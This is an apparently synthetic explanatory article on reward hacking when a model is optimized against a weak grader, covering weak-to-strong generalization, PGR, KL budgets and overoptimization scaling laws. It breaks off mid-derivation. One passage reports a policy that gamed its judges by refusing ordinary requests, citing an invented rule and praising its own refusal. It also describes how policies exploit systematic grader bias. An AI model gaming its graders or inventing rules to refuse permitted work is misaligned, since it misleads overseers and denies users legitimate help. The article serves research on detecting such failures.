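# How long a strong model can be trained against a weak grader before it exploits the grader's errors

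## What a weak grader is and how an optimization budget is measured

In machine learning, overoptimization occurs when a model's training score keeps rising while its performance on the intended task falls. The score comes from a grader, which can be a smaller model that supplies labels, a reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer), a language model acting as a judge, or a verifier (usually a program that checks answers). Most graders make mistakes, so training also rewards answers that score high by mistake. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

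In many experiments, the policy (the model being trained) first gets better at the real task and only later gets worse, while the grader's score rises throughout. Developers therefore have to decide how much optimization to allow, which is called the optimization budget. The turning point is the budget at which real performance peaks.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer should contain. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked each item as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of items met. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.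 On answers Qwen gave before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical items. It wrongly passed 10.3% and wrongly failed 6.8%. On science questions, it wrongly passed 19.8% of items and wrongly failed 4.4%.

GPT-4o-mini also made recurring kinds of mistakes. It would pass an item that asked for two things when the answer contained only one, credit a claim that the answer only implied, or accept a remark on the right topic in place of the specific point. Over the medical run, the share of newly credited items that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score reached 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of the gain. GPT-4o-mini's score was still near its highest at the end. The team ran each configuration only once, so the exact step at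 which the decline began is unreliable.

A weak grader is exploitable because its errors are regular. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias that depends on features of the answer, and random noise. A policy can learn to produce the features that the bias favours, but it cannot learn to exploit the noise. The evidence in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) fits this division, though researchers still dispute the larger picture. In one experiment, random verifier noise of up to 20% left performance within a point of clean training, while in another, systematic verifier error delayed training, stalled it or made it collapse.

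### Gold reward and proxy reward

Proxy reward is the grader's score, which training pushes up. Gold reward is the judgment that an experiment treats as the truth. The terms come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who wanted to measure overoptimization without paying for huge numbers of human comparisons. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The large model could then score every policy.

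"Gold" is thus a role in an experiment, and the judge that fills it can also be wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion that had learned from it. When the training judges reasoned step by step before scoring, gold reward rose until the end of the run. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented platform rule that forbade them, and append a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. In this setting, gold reward kept rising only because the policy was exploiting the gold judge as well as the training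 judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a medical run with a more accurate grader. When the reference panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained policy's answers had become longer, less relevant and less accurate. Whether the run had passed its turning point depends on which verdict counts as gold.

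### Imitating labels and optimizing a score

Evidence about weak graders comes from two kinds of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning on weak labels, in which the grader labels a fixed set of examples and the student (the usual name for the policy in this setting) learns to predict the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set up the standard experiment at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels and called its performance the ceiling.

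The student in this setup often does better than the grader whose labels it learned from, which is generalizing past the grader. To measure it, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − grader) / (ceiling − grader)

A student that only matches its grader has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Suppose the grader is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A student that peaks at 78% during training and finishes at 72% has a PGR of 18/30 = 0.6 at the peak and 12/30 = 0.4 at the end. Some students do peak within the first pass through the data and then get worse. PGR is more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap between the grader and the ceiling is narrow. With a grader at 85% and a ceiling at 90%, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.2.

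Training on labels can do only limited damage. Burns and colleagues point out that, with infinite data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy the grader, errors included, and its PGR would be zero. Too much training therefore tends to pull the student back towards the grader's level.

Optimization against a score has no such lower limit. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, the grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the 2026 experiments use GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. As the policy changes, so do the answers that reach the grader, and its judgments of them can become unreliable. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward, the reward rises and then falls, with no lower limit as optimization continues. Best-of-n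 applies similar pressure without changing the model, by drawing n answers from the policy and keeping the one that the grader scores highest.

PGR is hard to apply to these methods because a reward model only scores answers and doesn't write them, so it has no task performance of its own to serve as the zero point. In experiments with reward models, researchers usually report the change in gold reward from the initial policy instead.

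Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback uses both kinds of training in sequence: developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons, then optimize a policy against it. For one task, Burns and colleagues trained such a reward model on weak labels but did not optimize a policy against it. Their results on that task therefore measure the reward model's accuracy and cannot show how far a policy could safely be optimized against it.

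### Two senses of "weak"

A grader can be weak because it is less capable than the policy, or because it is less accurate than the reference that researchers use for evaluation. In many recent experiments, the grader is at least as large as the policy and counts as weak only because it is less accurate than the reference.

| Experiment | Model in training | Grader | Reference | Grader less capable than the policy? |
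|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | GPT-4-family models, up to GPT-4 | Smaller models of the same family | True labels | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 or 6 billion parameters | Reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Reward model of 6 billion parameters | In most runs, judging by size |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b | In some runs, judging by size |
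| Mahmoud and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Panel of three frontier models | Probably not |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B plus an added bias | The same judge without the bias | No |

Other experiments use the same design. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares training judges as small as Qwen2.5-3B with the larger GPT-OSS-20B and reserves GPT-OSS-120B for evaluation. The experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) come closest to a true gold reward. Their policy, a four-billion-parameter model, explains the decisions of executable rules, so a program can check every explanation exactly. The researchers broke the checker in seven ways and trained a policy against each broken version while the intact one scored every answer. They acknowledge that this precision makes the setup less general.

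The distinction matters when applying a result from one setting to another. Burns and colleagues expected a student to surpass a less capable grader because the student already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the weak labels only need to elicit it. That argument is much weaker when a four-billion-parameter policy trains against a judge seven times its size, since the judge may well have knowledge the policy lacks. Experiments with a large but biased judge are fairly direct evidence for a developer who uses a cheap judge where an expensive one would be better, but less direct evidence for people who must supervise a model with more knowledge than they have.

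### Units for the budget

Steps and epochs are the simplest units. A step is one update of the policy, and an epoch is one pass through the training prompts. How much the policy changes in a step or epoch depends on choices unrelated to the grader, such as the learning rate and the number of answers per update. Mahmoud and colleagues used a learning rate about four times that of Liu and colleagues, so by step 200 the policies in the two experiments had changed by different amounts.

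KL divergence measures the change itself. For a given prompt, take the answers that the current policy produces, work out for each one how many times more likely it is under the current policy than under the initial one, and average the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If training restricted a policy to outputs that held half of its original probability mass, without changing their relative probabilities, the policy would be log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from where it started. At 5 nats, it would be restricted to outputs that held about 1/150 of the original mass.

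Papers report KL per sequence (the whole answer) or per token (a word or piece of a word), and the two figures can differ greatly. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens, so a KL of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat for an answer of 100 tokens and 20 nats for one of 2,000. Answer length can also change during training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the mean answer grew to 4.1 times its original length, so a constant KL per token would have hidden a fourfold increase per answer. KL figures can also compare different pairs of distributions. Mahmoud and colleagues compute a per-token KL between the current policy with the rubric in its prompt and the same policy without it, which is useful but does not measure distance from the initial policy.

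For best-of-n the budget is the number n, and a simple formula turns it into nats. Give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the initial policy's answers that score no higher. A single random draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so an answer of rank u becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of log u over the selected answers is −1/n, and the average logarithm of the whole factor is therefore

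KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The derivation assumes that no single answer is likely enough to appear twice among the n draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Even with unlimited draws, selection can at most pick the better answer every time, which is 0.69 nats from the starting model, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The error is usually negligible for long free-form answers but can be very large for multiple-choice questions.

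The formula does not include the grader's quality. Choosing the best of 1,000 long answers moves the output distribution by about 5.9 nats whether the grader is excellent or useless, so you cannot tell from the number of nats alone how much of the movement was exploitation. Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement or the same damage, so Gao and colleagues advised against using KL to compare methods, though they found clean trends with it within a single method.

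The last unit is the proxy reward attained. Measured this way, reinforcement learning and best-of-n are much closer together, but reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold reward. This unit's weakness is that many scores have a ceiling. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, most policies trained against judges that did not reason eventually got the maximum score of 9, after which the proxy reward could not measure further optimization.

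### Three claims inside the idea of a boundary

The idea that a budget separates learning from exploitation contains three claims, and they need separate tests because one can hold where another fails.

One claim is that real performance has a single peak, but not every run shows one. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92.1% of medical items, the HealthBench score rose until step 350 and then held roughly level to the end. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in eight runs, and in two of them the policy did not find it in the time allowed. A run without a peak may have been too short to show one, which makes the claim harder to refute.

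A developer may not also be able to predict, from the budget and known facts about the grader and the policy, when gold reward will peak. The eight runs by Wang and colleagues give some reason for caution. All eight used the same policy, underlying judge and size of bonus for the biased feature, but exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in the six runs where it appeared, depending on the bias and the dataset. The onset of exploitation is not quite the same as the peak of gold reward, but a step limit that suited one of these runs would have been far too early or too late for another.

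The third claim is that developers can detect the peak without gold labels, which they usually lack or cannot afford at every checkpoint. They cannot use the proxy reward to do this. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it, even when the panel's score had peaked around the middle. Detecting the peak requires a signal that training does not itself push upward. A developer who has such a signal but cannot predict the peak can still train past it and return to a saved checkpoint. Without a signal, even a developer with a good prediction has to fix the budget in advance and trust that the new grader fails in the same way as the old ones.

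## Finding the peak when a model is trained on weak labels

Burns and colleagues found early evidence of a turning point in training on weak labels. They had true labels for their test questions, so they could track a student's real accuracy during training. Their GPT-4-family models spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so the gap between student and grader ranged from small to as large as the gap between a GPT-2-level model and GPT-4.

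The experiments used three kinds of task. The natural language processing (NLP) tasks were 22 public classification datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, converted into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the student had to name the best next move in a puzzle. In the reward modeling task, it had to predict which of two answers in a ChatGPT dialog a human labeler preferred. The amount of training and the results differed between tasks.

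| Task | Training | PGR after plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | Up to 2 epochs, stopped on held-out weak labels | Above 20% even with very weak graders, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs, no early stopping | Near zero with the weakest graders, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR fell |
| Reward modeling | 1 epoch, no early stopping | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR did not fall |

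On chess, some students trained with a much weaker grader did worse after five epochs than the same model without fine-tuning. They may have done better earlier in training, but Burns and colleagues plotted accuracy during training only for reward modeling and some of the NLP datasets.

For chess, they narrowed the gap between the labeling model and its student without changing the training budget. They trained a slightly larger model on the weak labels, had it label new puzzles for a larger model, and repeated this up to the largest student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size, where it had previously flattened out. The method brought only small improvements on NLP tasks and none on reward modeling.

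### Where accuracy peaks

In reward modeling, students close to their grader in size typically improved throughout the single epoch of training. When the size gap was larger, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the epoch ended.

To measure how much the decline lowered PGR, Burns and colleagues compared the final student with the best checkpoint, which they picked using the true test labels. They called this "cheating" because the setup assumes that nobody has those labels. The best checkpoint had a PGR about 5 points higher than the final one, which is a lot relative to the usual 10% but leaves most of the gap open. On this task, it helped more to first fine-tune the student on the text of the dialogs, without any preference labels, which raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. Combined with stopping at the true peak, this brought PGR to between 30% and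 40%.

On NLP tasks, PGR was 15 points higher at the best checkpoint than at the final one. A developer without true labels could have chosen the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out weak labels, but PGR there was 10 points below the best. Stopping on weak labels therefore recovered only about a third of the 15 points.

These gains are probably a little too large because, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, the highest of many noisy accuracy measurements tends to be one that got lucky. But the figures are medians over all pairs of student and grader, including pairs close in ability, which hardly decline. For large gaps on NLP tasks, stopping on true labels beat stopping on weak labels by 15 points instead of 10. Burns and colleagues do not give a reusable number of steps for the peak, and their curves suggest that no single number would work, since the same epoch of training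 was too long for some pairs but not for others.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples, usually over repeated passes through the data. More data reduces the problem, and a held-out validation set reveals it. The students in these experiments got worse during their first pass, when every example was new. They were learning how the grader answers, which carries over to examples outside the training set.

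The training loss shows why more data would not help. Suppose the grader gives a probability w that the answer to a question is yes, and the student gives a probability f. The cross-entropy loss on that question is

CE(f, w) = −w log f − (1 − w) log(1 − f)

and it is smallest when f = w. The true label appears nowhere in it. With unlimited data, the loss determines the student's answer to every possible question, which is why a perfectly fitted student would have a PGR of zero. With limited data, many different students fit the labels about equally well, and pretraining influences which of them training arrives at. The student does better than its grader only because it has not fitted the labels completely.

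This argument assumes that the grader's errors depend on the question in a way the student can learn. If the grader instead made errors at random, less than half the time, a student with unlimited data would learn that the true answer is the more likely label on every kind of question, and its PGR would approach 1.

Burns and colleagues tested both cases with simple linear classifiers on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. In one version, the grader used a subset of the student's input features, so the student could reproduce the grader exactly, and it barely improved on the grader. In another, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as that grader's, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a grader that the student could reproduce. The student ended up close to that grader's original accuracy,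 which means it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Large image classifiers can be similarly insensitive to random errors. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), a fifth of the training images had random labels, and the larger, deeper networks showed essentially no late decline.

Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from standard remedies for ordinary overfitting when they trained students on weak labels. They tried stronger weight decay, dropout, low-rank updates (which restrict how fine-tuning can change the model) and averaging the weights over training.

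### Why held-out weak labels miss the peak

A developer without true labels can hold out some weakly labeled examples and stop training when the student's accuracy on them is highest. This is a good way to stop before the student memorizes its training labels, but a poor way to stop before it copies the grader's errors, because accuracy on weak labels only measures agreement with the grader.

For yes-or-no questions, the relation is exact. Let s be the grader's accuracy, a the share of the grader's correct answers that the student also gives, and b the share of the grader's wrong answers that the student copies. Then

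agreement with the grader = s·a + (1 − s)·b

true accuracy = s·a + (1 − s)·(1 − b)

When the student copies more errors, b rises, and agreement goes up by the same amount that accuracy goes down. The invented numbers below illustrate this for two students whose grader is right 70% of the time.

| Student | Stage | Correct answers shared (a) | Errors copied (b) | Agreement with grader | True accuracy |
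|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Middle of training | 80% | 60% | 74% | 68% |
| Small | End of training | 90% | 70% | 84% | 72% |
| Large | Middle of training | 80% | 20% | 62% | 80% |
| Large | End of training | 90% | 60% | 81% | 75% |

The large student loses five points of accuracy in the second half of training while its agreement with the grader rises by 19 points. A developer who watched only the held-out weak labels would keep the final checkpoint.

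A student that was always right would agree with the grader exactly as often as the grader is right, so agreement above the grader's accuracy means the student is copying at least some of the grader's errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement often noticeably exceeded the grader's accuracy, on all three kinds of task and at all model sizes.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also changed the training target so that the student had less reason to copy. Their auxiliary confidence loss adds a second term to the usual one:

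L = (1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, f̂)

Here f̂ is the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. The formula is equivalent to training on the blended label (1 − α)·w + α·f̂. Suppose the grader gives yes a probability of 30% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can still favor yes although the grader favors no.

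They raised α from zero to its maximum over the first fifth of training, so that the student started by learning the task from the weak labels. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the rounding cutoff separately for each batch so that half of the student's predictions became yes, to match the balanced datasets.

With the weakest grader and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on NLP tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the grader's mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. When the gap between student and grader was large, the loss also reduced the advantage of stopping on true labels instead of weak labels from 15 points of PGR to about 5.

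The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and on some datasets it did not help or made results worse. It reinforces the student's confident predictions, so it can help only when most of them are right. The batch-by-batch cutoff is practical only for classification with few possible answers.

### Larger students decline more but copy less

Two findings seem to conflict. Accuracy falls during training mainly when the student is much stronger than its grader, which suggests that strong students are especially prone to copying the grader's errors. Yet when Burns and colleagues compared students of different sizes, the larger ones consistently copied fewer of those errors. Differences between tasks cannot explain the apparent conflict, because both findings appear on NLP tasks and on reward modeling.

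The most convincing explanation is that the findings measure different things. The comparison by size counts the errors each student ends up copying, while the decline depends on how much that count grows during training. In the invented example above, the large student ends up copying fewer of the errors than the small one, 60% against 70%. But its share was only 20% halfway through, so later training could harm it much more. The small student copied most of the errors early on, and later training still helped it because it was also learning more of the grader's correct answers.

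Burns and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They tracked agreement during training on three datasets, and when the errors came from a weak model, the student often generalized at first and then learned the errors. The curves compare different kinds of error but not students of different sizes, so the explanation still rests partly on inference.

The grader's quality probably also contributes. The gap between student and grader can be wide because the student is large or because the grader is poor, and a poor grader supplies more wrong labels. A student that copies half of its grader's errors loses 20 points of accuracy if the grader is right 60% of the time, but 10 points if the grader is right 80% of the time. A student could therefore copy a smaller share of a poor grader's errors and still lose more accuracy.

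Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit another model's mistakes when they have relatively little fine-tuning data. If so, the larger students are slow to copy errors but may well do so with more data or time. The comparison between sizes is also ambiguous. The paper describes the students as trained without early stopping, but its appendix on NLP tasks says that weak labels were used to decide when to stop training. If the students stopped at different points, that could account for some of the difference between sizes.

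### Equal accuracy, different peaks

The kind of mistake a grader makes affects when the decline comes, or whether it comes at all. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model, placing the errors on random questions, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the questions a strong model was most or least sure about. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the student learned them much faster than it learned a weak model's errors. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training. A grader's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to decide how long to train.

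They also tested an extreme case in which copying was trivial, adding the grader's verdict to every prompt, followed by a question asking what the student thought. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8. When there is so little to gain, no choice of stopping point can help much.

Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, especially if they learn from human data as current models do. Their students had no such training in predicting the small language models that served as graders. With human graders, the decline could therefore start sooner, and the gain before it could be smaller, than in these experiments.

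### What later tests found

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues studied the question on reasoning tasks, where the student learns from written solutions instead of yes-or-no labels. They had the small chat models of the Llama 3 and Deepseek families solve problems from GSM8K (grade-school math) and MATH (harder competition problems), then trained the large base models of the same families on the solutions. To reduce wrong solutions, they asked the small model each question ten times and kept only the questions on which its most common answer came up often enough. The trained student then answered the discarded questions, and they added its more consistent answers to the training set.

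| Student and benchmark | Grader's accuracy | Student trained on all weak solutions | Student trained on true solutions | PGR without filtering | Best PGR with filtering and relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.4% | 7% | 121% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 36% | 121% |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 75.7% | 51% | 90% |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 19.6% | 66% | 127% |

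Shi and colleagues attribute the low figures without filtering to overfitting on wrong solutions. They trained every student for two epochs and did not report accuracy along the way, so their results don't show whether accuracy peaked during training, or when. A student that peaked early and then declined could have the same final PGR as one that never learned much. The gains from filtering show that wrong solutions did harm, but not that the harm grew with training.

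Some of these PGR figures are also fragile. The gap between grader and ceiling for Llama 3 on GSM8K is only 5.6 percentage points, and the 7% the student recovered amounts to about five questions out of 1,319. On MATH, Shi and colleagues tested on 500 problems. When they retested one filtered Deepseek student on 5,000, its PGR fell from 120% to 99%. Values above 100% mean the student outperformed a copy trained on the true solutions, so the ceiling is not an upper limit.

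Shi and colleagues did find a peak when they varied the strictness of the filter. For Llama 3 on MATH, filtering alone gave a PGR of 36% when they kept questions with at least 30% agreement among the grader's answers, 113% at 70% agreement, and −13% when they required unanimity. Stricter filters removed more wrong solutions, but they also removed the harder questions and narrowed the range of topics. The best threshold varied by task and model, and they leave choosing it automatically to future work. A developer without true labels therefore has much the same problem choosing a threshold as choosing when to stop training.

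EleutherAI repeated the original NLP experiment with open models, using labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B to train Llama 3 8B. They trained for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the highest ROC AUC on held-out weak labels. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Llama beat Qwen on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. This supports the basic effect, but EleutherAI did not report true accuracy over training, so it is unclear how far their checkpoints were from the true peak.

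The EleutherAI team's setup was also unlikely to show much of a decline. Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as its grader, which by the team's rule of thumb means about 256 times as much pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues tested gaps up to several orders of magnitude larger. The EleutherAI team also used the confidence loss by default, which reduces the decline. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). By their estimate, a pair of models this size falls in a range where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect.

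The EleutherAI team also tried to limit copying by having the trained student relabel its own training data, training a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeating the process. They reasoned that even a copy that reproduced its training labels exactly would do no worse than the first student. Results did not consistently improve. That would be expected if the first student had copied few errors, although the team also suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

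Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tracked the student's error throughout fine-tuning, but in a simulation. The student, the grader and the truth are each a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the grader's direction only approximates the truth. Over 2,000 steps, students that started close to the truth quickly beat the grader and then slowly drifted back towards the grader's level of error, while a student that started far from the truth never beat the grader.

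Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, fine-tuning hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B on labels from one-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned for a single epoch "to mitigate overfitting", so they assumed that longer training would reduce accuracy and did not measure the decline. Their accuracy curves show how much pretraining a student needs before it can beat its grader, but not when fine-tuning should stop.

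In the experiments from *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a mainly theoretical paper, the student's accuracy similarly rose and then fell, often settling at about the grader's level or below it. The grader's accuracy is therefore not a guaranteed minimum in practice. The paper also shows that students with limited data can beat their grader without early stopping.

More recent work has improved PGR mainly by changing the method instead of the budget. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a grader with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a best PGR of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days. One of the agents' methods reached 0.68 by training for two epochs on the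 half of the data the grader was most confident about, then for three more on all of it at a lower learning rate. Evidently, a fairly long training run can still end well above the grader if the data order and learning rate are right.

But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR computed from true labels. They were therefore using true labels to choose methods, and Burns and colleagues had called it cheating to use true labels to choose a checkpoint. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by half a point, which was within the noise.

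## Finding the peak when a model is optimized against a reward score

A policy optimized against a reward score can end up worse than when it started, whereas a student that fits weak labels too closely ends up roughly as good as its grader. In October 2022, Gao and colleagues published the first extensive measurements of where gold reward peaks during this kind of optimization.

To make 100,000 comparisons, they had their gold reward model score two answers to the same prompt and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because their predictions were barely better than chance. The policies were GPT-3 models, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already been trained on human-written answers.

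They optimized these policies with best-of-n and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy. Except in one set of experiments on KL penalties, the objective did not penalize the policy's total distance from its starting point. They set the initial policy's average gold reward to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is an improvement of one standard deviation.

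### Where the fitted formulas put the peak

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described gold reward well if they measured the budget by the square root of KL, d = √KL. For best-of-n, the formula is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the methods. Roughly, α determines how quickly gold reward rises at first, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses.

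The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/2β, where KL is α²/4β² and gold reward is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where gold reward is β·d*.

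The table works this out for invented coefficients, with α = 1 throughout.

| Method | β | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.30 | 2.8 nats | 0.83 | 11 nats |
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.3 nats | 1.25 | 25 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |
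| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 106 nats | 3.09 | 786 nats |

For best-of-n, a peak at 4 nats corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Whatever the coefficients, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before optimization.

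In reinforcement learning, the position of the peak is very sensitive to β because β appears inside an exponential. If the true value is 0.40 and a developer estimates 0.36, the formula puts the peak at 35 nats instead of 20. But the curve is fairly flat around its peak, so stopping at 35 loses less than 5% of the gain. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses about 5%, and stopping at twice the ideal loses about 8%. For best-of-n, the corresponding losses are 9% and 17%. If the formulas hold, a developer needs only a rough estimate of the peak, and it's better to stop somewhat early than to overshoot by the same factor.

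### How well the formulas predicted new data

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold rewards accurately. This is good evidence for the formula because they chose it before collecting the new data. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest. This is a weaker test because they already had the full curves when they chose the formula.

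The reinforcement learning formula is also wrong for very small budgets, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. This limits how developers can use the results, because they can observe the proxy reward but need gold rewards to estimate α and β. The formulas can extend a gold-reward curve measured over a small range of budgets, but can't locate the peak for a new grader without gold-reward measurements.

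The formulas also describe averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. In an example from Gao et al., a 12-million-parameter reward model was used to choose among a policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.95 for the pothole. Stopping at the first peak would have given the right answer, but the gold model gave the pothole a slightly higher score.

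### How the size of the reward model moves the peak

To isolate the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every reward model, and β was smaller for larger ones, so their peaks came later and were higher.

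Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small drop in β can allow much more optimization. With the invented numbers in the table, reducing β from 0.40 to 0.30 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats. Policy size had less effect, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons improved gold reward after optimization, but α and β did not follow trends as clean as those for model size. Four passes over the same data gave no better gold reward than one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data gave a clear improvement.

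All the reward models, including the gold one, used the GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because their reward models may be substantially correlated. A proxy that shares the gold model's mistakes looks more accurate than it would if it were compared with human judgments, so the peak could come earlier if human raters were the reference.

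### Why random noise does not explain the fall

In the simplest model of an imperfect grader, the score is the gold reward plus random noise. If that noise were the grader's only error, gold reward would keep rising as optimization continued.

Suppose the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is an error that is independent of X, and both are normally distributed. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold reward is

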